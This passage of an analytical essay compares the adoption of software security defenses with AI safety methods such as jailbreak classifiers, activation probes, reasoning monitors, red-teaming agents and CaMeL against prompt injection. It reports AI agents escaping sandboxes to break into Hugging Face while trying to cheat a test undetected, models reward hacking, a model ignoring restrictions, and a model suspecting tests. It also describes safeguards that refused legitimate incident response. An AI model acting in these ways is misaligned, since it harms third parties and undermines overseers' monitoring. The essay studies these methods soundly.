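The European Union regulates sellers through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software sold there. The first duties took effect on September 11, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and fuller details within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty also covers products already on the market, but it applies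 only when there is "reliable evidence" of abuse by an attacker (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*).

The rest of the law applies from December 11, 2027. Products must then reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and most will need free security updates for at least five years (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

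The requirement for secure defaults could matter most for these defenses, because many of them were available for years before anyone switched them on. Long support periods also give manufacturers a reason to prevent bugs, since they would otherwise have to keep fixing them for free. But most companies will assess their own products, and the fines do not compensate users, who will still bear much of the loss from an attack.

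## What the record suggests for AI safety methods

Developers of AI models also have to decide how much speed, money or usefulness to give up for protection that mostly benefits other people. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. It includes the overhead of running a safety method, the harmless requests the model then refuses, and the tasks it can no longer complete.

If the factors that predicted adoption of software defenses also apply to AI, developers should prefer methods that work on an existing model, slow it by no more than about 5 to 10 percent, and rarely interfere with legitimate use. Their choices in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this prediction. But this evidence covers only about two years, and most measurements come from companies testing their own methods.

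### Classifiers around the model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried to stop jailbreaks by adding two smaller models, called classifiers, to Claude. One checks the user's request. The other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a model generate training examples from it. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. To cover a new danger, the developers can update the list and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude.

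In automated tests, Claude refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14 percent without them. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people competing for rewards of up to $15,000, but it refused harmless requests far more often.

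Sharma and colleagues considered these costs practical. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, wrote that the costs had limited the system's use, and removed most of them with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of one), it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe turns these into an estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful:

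p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model already calculates x, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

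The new system works in stages:

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing its answer.
2. If the score is above a threshold, which happened for about 5.5 percent of traffic, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier model.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

Because an alarm from the probe only leads to another check, the developers could make the probe sensitive without refusing many more requests. Cunningham and colleagues compared the result with earlier designs:

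| System | Compute, relative to the 2025 design | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attack attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The 2025 design added 23.7 percent to running costs, while the latest one adds less than 1 percent. The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported for the older design, but Cunningham and colleagues' own figure for the older design is only 0.073 percent. They also found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system. At the older design's rate they would have found about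 four, so the difference could be due to chance.

The method's overhead fell nearly thirtyfold within a year, which supports the earlier point that low overhead is partly a result of adoption. Judged by its first version, the method had an overhead well above what software companies usually accepted.

### Probes in production

Google was working on a similar design for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary security work. The best probes performed about as well as a full language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8 percent of cases where the probe was uncertain to a language model reduced errors further, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since used probes in public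 versions of Gemini.

The probes did not transfer easily to new conditions. Those trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team changed how the probes combined the scores of individual tokens. Even the improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a probe slows a working server. The company Reflection AI ran its Beam model on four graphics processors for 64 simultaneous users. With the probe on the same processors, the server produced 4.8 percent less text, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6 percent. But the fifth processor added 25 percent more hardware, so output per processor fell by about 20 percent. Unless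 one extra processor can serve several copies of the model, 4.8 percent is the fairer estimate of the loss.

The probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages in test conversations, compared with 72.7 percent for a general-purpose language model reading the text. The team also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. If every attack the probe flagged is counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. The attackers had not known about the probe, so this test has the same weakness as Cowan's 1998 tests of StackGuard.

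Anthropic and Google built their probes to catch users who misuse a model. As *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out, neither system addresses misalignment, in which the model itself pursues something its developers do not want. Later that year, developers began using probes for misalignment too. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect a model gaming its score instead of doing the assigned task. The probes found cases that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed. Goodfire sells tools for examining models' internals, so it has a commercial interest in this result. But OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring, below an AI reviewer, automated investigators and people.

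### Alarms about harmless requests

Coverity found that people ignored its static analyzer once more than about 30 percent of its reports were false. AI developers usually publish instead the share of harmless conversations that set off an alarm, which can be small even when nearly every alarm is false.

Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. If a service handled a million sessions, 100 of them malicious, and the probe caught 93 of those, it would also flag about 5,600 harmless sessions, so 98 percent of its alarms would be false. No security team would check them all by hand for long. A probe that uses little compute therefore needs a more accurate second stage, much as Coverity reserved its most sophisticated analysis for suppressing false reports.

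A false alarm from a classifier can stop a customer's work, whereas one from a static analyzer wastes a programmer's time. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that this happened to the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, when its staff were investigating a break-in. Commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish studying an attack from preparing one. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and ran it on their own machines. Overcautious safeguards can therefore lead legitimate users to switch to models without them.

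OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*. This resembles the exception lists for DEP. Such lists make a strict default tolerable, but someone has to decide who belongs on them.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can check this text for signs of misbehavior. This method requires no change to the monitored model, and it can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI uses it to detect reward hacking and other misbehavior in its frontier models and in agents used inside the company.

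The second model takes computing power, and developers also give up a convenient way to train. If they penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to stop mentioning cheating and still cheat. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning itself, even though it could easily make some of that text more presentable. This part of the alignment tax is hard to express as a percentage, and a developer can apply this restraint inconsistently by mistake. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI had graded models' reasoning during training without meaning to. The evidence made the company less worried about those cases, but it kept its policy because it expected that enough pressure would make reasoning less informative.

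Readable reasoning may not last even if developers are careful. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post from September 2026, quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than earlier ones. OpenAI wrote that if the trend continued, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behavior.

A method can therefore spread because it adds little overhead, then stop working on more capable models. Software defenses also weakened as attackers improved, but a stack canary does not depend on how capable the protected program is. Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on how that model behaves, which may change with each new generation. OpenAI is considering activation monitoring as an alternative. However, Alfano and colleagues did not test their probe on models that deliberately try to evade it, and they call its performance on such models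 an open question.

### Red-teaming without a crash

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model to find its failures. Like a fuzzer, a red team produces a concrete example, which is harder to dismiss than a prediction. Alfano and colleagues automated the work with an AI agent that watches the target's responses and can return to an earlier point in a conversation to try something else. AFL similarly builds on inputs that reach new parts of a program. Within 256 queries per goal, the agent got Beam to misbehave on 84 of 100 harmful goals, compared with 54 for an established method.

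A fuzzer has succeeded when the program crashes, but whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of judgment, especially in computer security. Alfano and colleagues had a language model work through a fixed series of policy questions about each passage, and left the passage unlabeled if the possible answers led to different verdicts. Their probe's scores therefore depend on another AI model's judgment and exclude the most doubtful passages.

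AI failures are also harder to reproduce than software crashes. OSS-Fuzz confirms that a bug is gone by rerunning the input that caused the crash. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI tried something similar after a model built to work alone for long periods ignored restrictions during internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and then replayed some of the original situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehavior. But the model did not always attempt the same thing again, because its behavior is partly random and OpenAI could not recreate the situations exactly.

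A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, whereas ordinary software does not become more reliable while someone fuzzes it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in over 80 percent of them that it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals they associated with that suspicion, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 percent. Anthropic thought that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and the model's predecessor had done slightly worse, but the original result of zero was still too optimistic.

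OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and adversarial audits. Software companies also combined methods, keeping their mitigations after they adopted fuzzing.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which changes the structure of an AI system to stop prompt injection, whereas adding a classifier leaves that structure unchanged. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping that an AI agent will obey them. An agent normally receives its user's request and the email as one stream of text, so it can't reliably separate commands from data. The `greet` overflow involved a similar confusion, in which the processor used part of a user's input as a return address.

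Suppose a user asks an agent to send Ana the file she requests in her latest email. CaMeL would turn the request into a short program like this:

```python
mail = latest_email(sender="ana@example.com")
name = ask_quarantined("Which file does she want?", mail)
send_email(to="ana@example.com", attachment=find_file(name))
```

1. A privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone. It never sees the email.
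2. An interpreter, ordinary software with no AI in it, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A quarantined model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns the name of a file.
4. The interpreter keeps a label on each piece of data that records where it came from and who may receive it.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If Ana may not see the file, the message does not go out.

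If the email also contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger, that instruction may cause the quarantined model to return the wrong file name, but the model cannot add a step to the program or change the recipient. The check in step 5 prevents Ana from receiving a confidential file by this route.

Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels capabilities. These labels describe what may happen to a piece of data, whereas the capabilities of the 1960s gave a program access to an object. Both are meant to limit a compromised component to what someone has authorized.

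CaMeL's developers tested it on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks such as counting a user's appointments for the day. CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent, and typically used nearly three times as many tokens. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the benchmark's prompt injections. It does not guarantee that the quarantined model reads an email correctly, so an attacker could still cause the user to receive a false summary.

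An agent that runs on CaMeL uses almost three times as many tokens, so its alignment tax is far higher than that of an agent with a probe. The people who build each agent also have to write security policies for its tools. But CaMeL works with existing models, and one agent can benefit even if no others use it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL agents will fail fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. For now, CaMeL, like CHERI, gives strong protection in tests but costs too much and takes too much extra work for most products.

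### Filtered training data and formal guarantees

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Some developers have done this. It is likely to give only partial protection, at least against cyberattacks, because a model that is good at programming in general can probably work out much of what the missing texts would have taught it.

Filtering training data suits open-weight models because the protection is part of the model. A classifier on a company's servers doesn't protect against misuse of copies that people run elsewhere. But a developer has to choose what to filter out before an expensive training run, and removing attack material may also make the model less useful to defenders.

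The most ambitious proposals call for AI systems with mathematical guarantees. The approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) would require developers to write a mathematical model of how the system affects the world and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate.

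Recent proofs about software make it less far-fetched to guarantee that an AI agent will not harm anyone, since AI can now do most of the proving. But the proofs about 123 open-source libraries concerned memory errors, which are easy to define and involve only a program and its own memory. A guarantee against harm would need a definition of harm and an accurate description of the agent's surroundings, including other people, and nobody has either.

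OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers prepare safety case documentation before they continue large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable, like those required in aviation and nuclear power. The paper describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge as models grow and make rigorous arguments difficult.

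### Does control over the whole system help?

The developers of leading AI models seem to be in a better position than most software companies. They train the model, run it on their own servers and can change its safeguards overnight, much as Apple could coordinate its processors and operating systems. Adoption has been correspondingly fast for methods that fit around an existing model:

| Method | Cost to the developer | Who has to act | Position by late 2026 |
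|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe and classifier | Probably under 1% more compute | Model developer | Running on Claude |
| Google's probes | Less than 1/10,000 of a language-model check | Model developer | In public versions of Gemini |
| OpenAI's monitoring since August 2026 | About 20% more compute | Model developer | In use |
| Filtering of training data | Retraining, and lost ability in the filtered subject | Model developer | Used by some developers |
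| CaMeL | Nearly three times the tokens, 7 points fewer tasks completed | Builder of each agent | Research prototype |
| Formal guarantees | Unknown | Model developer, with new methods | Proposal |

OpenAI's monitoring is an exception to the 5 to 10 percent rule. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports an overhead of 20 percent. OpenAI may have been able to accept this partly because customers do not directly notice how much computing power goes into monitoring a training run. But developers compete for computing power, so a rival that skips the monitoring could train a larger model with the same machines.

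Developers also have no control over the system beyond their own servers. Companies that build agents on top of a model decide whether to use a defense like CaMeL, and people who download open weights choose their own safeguards. Even within one company, a safeguard may not be running everywhere, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident as a trigger

That month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face. Goodfire explains that the agents were trying to find out how to cheat on the test without getting caught. OpenAI's later report, which Henry quotes, acknowledged that the company's system for monitoring reasoning had not been running on these agents. OpenAI wrote that the version in use by the time of the report would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI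 was judging its own product in hindsight, but its account suggests that the most important gap was in coverage.

Over the next four months, OpenAI made several changes that slowed its research or took computing resources away from training. It first imposed strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". In August it announced a two-week pause in some development and the new monitoring. By late September, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen said that the company was monitoring all training runs and had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing resources away from training, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the monitoring covered every internal use of a model with access to tools.

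The timing suggests that the incident caused these changes, but OpenAI disputes part of that account. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, a different model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its rules required a pause at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the measures as part of a broader tightening as models became more capable. A company facing criticism has reason to present its changes as planned, but the earlier trouble with the long-running model supports OpenAI's account. By July 20, OpenAI had already spent several weeks using a monitor that follows that model's whole course of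 action.

The incident therefore looks more like Spectre than like the Morris worm. OpenAI already had monitoring it could extend, and the break-in probably increased how much delay and computing power it would accept. But companies don't always need an incident to adopt a defense. Sharma and colleagues developed their classifiers to meet commitments Anthropic had made in advance about more capable models. Few software companies had made similar commitments about memory safety.

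### When a partial defense is not enough

Partial defenses that are easy to adopt may also give developers false confidence. OpenAI relied on sandboxes that failed to contain its most capable models. Similarly, FreeBSD's kernel had stack canaries, but not in the vulnerable function. A company that can truthfully say it monitors its models may feel less pressure to check which ones it leaves out.

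The usual approach is to combine several imperfect layers of defense, which works best if they fail in different situations. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that theirs do. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed with those of a separate classifier less often than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other, so combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks. But these attacks came from people, and a model trying to avoid detection might defeat several layers for the same reason.

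Partial protection also worked in software partly because most failures did limited damage. If an exploit got past a canary on one machine, the vendor could patch the bug before most other users were harmed. AI developers can often do the same, as OpenAI did after July. But a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon may need to succeed only once. In Alfano and colleagues' replay, attackers had originally succeeded at 77 of 88 kinds of harmful behavior, and with the probe running, at least one attack still went unflagged for 16 of them. That would be an excellent result for a web server at less than 5 percent overhead, but it might be inadequate for the most dangerous uses of AI. The history of software defenses does not show that developers will adopt something stronger before they have to.
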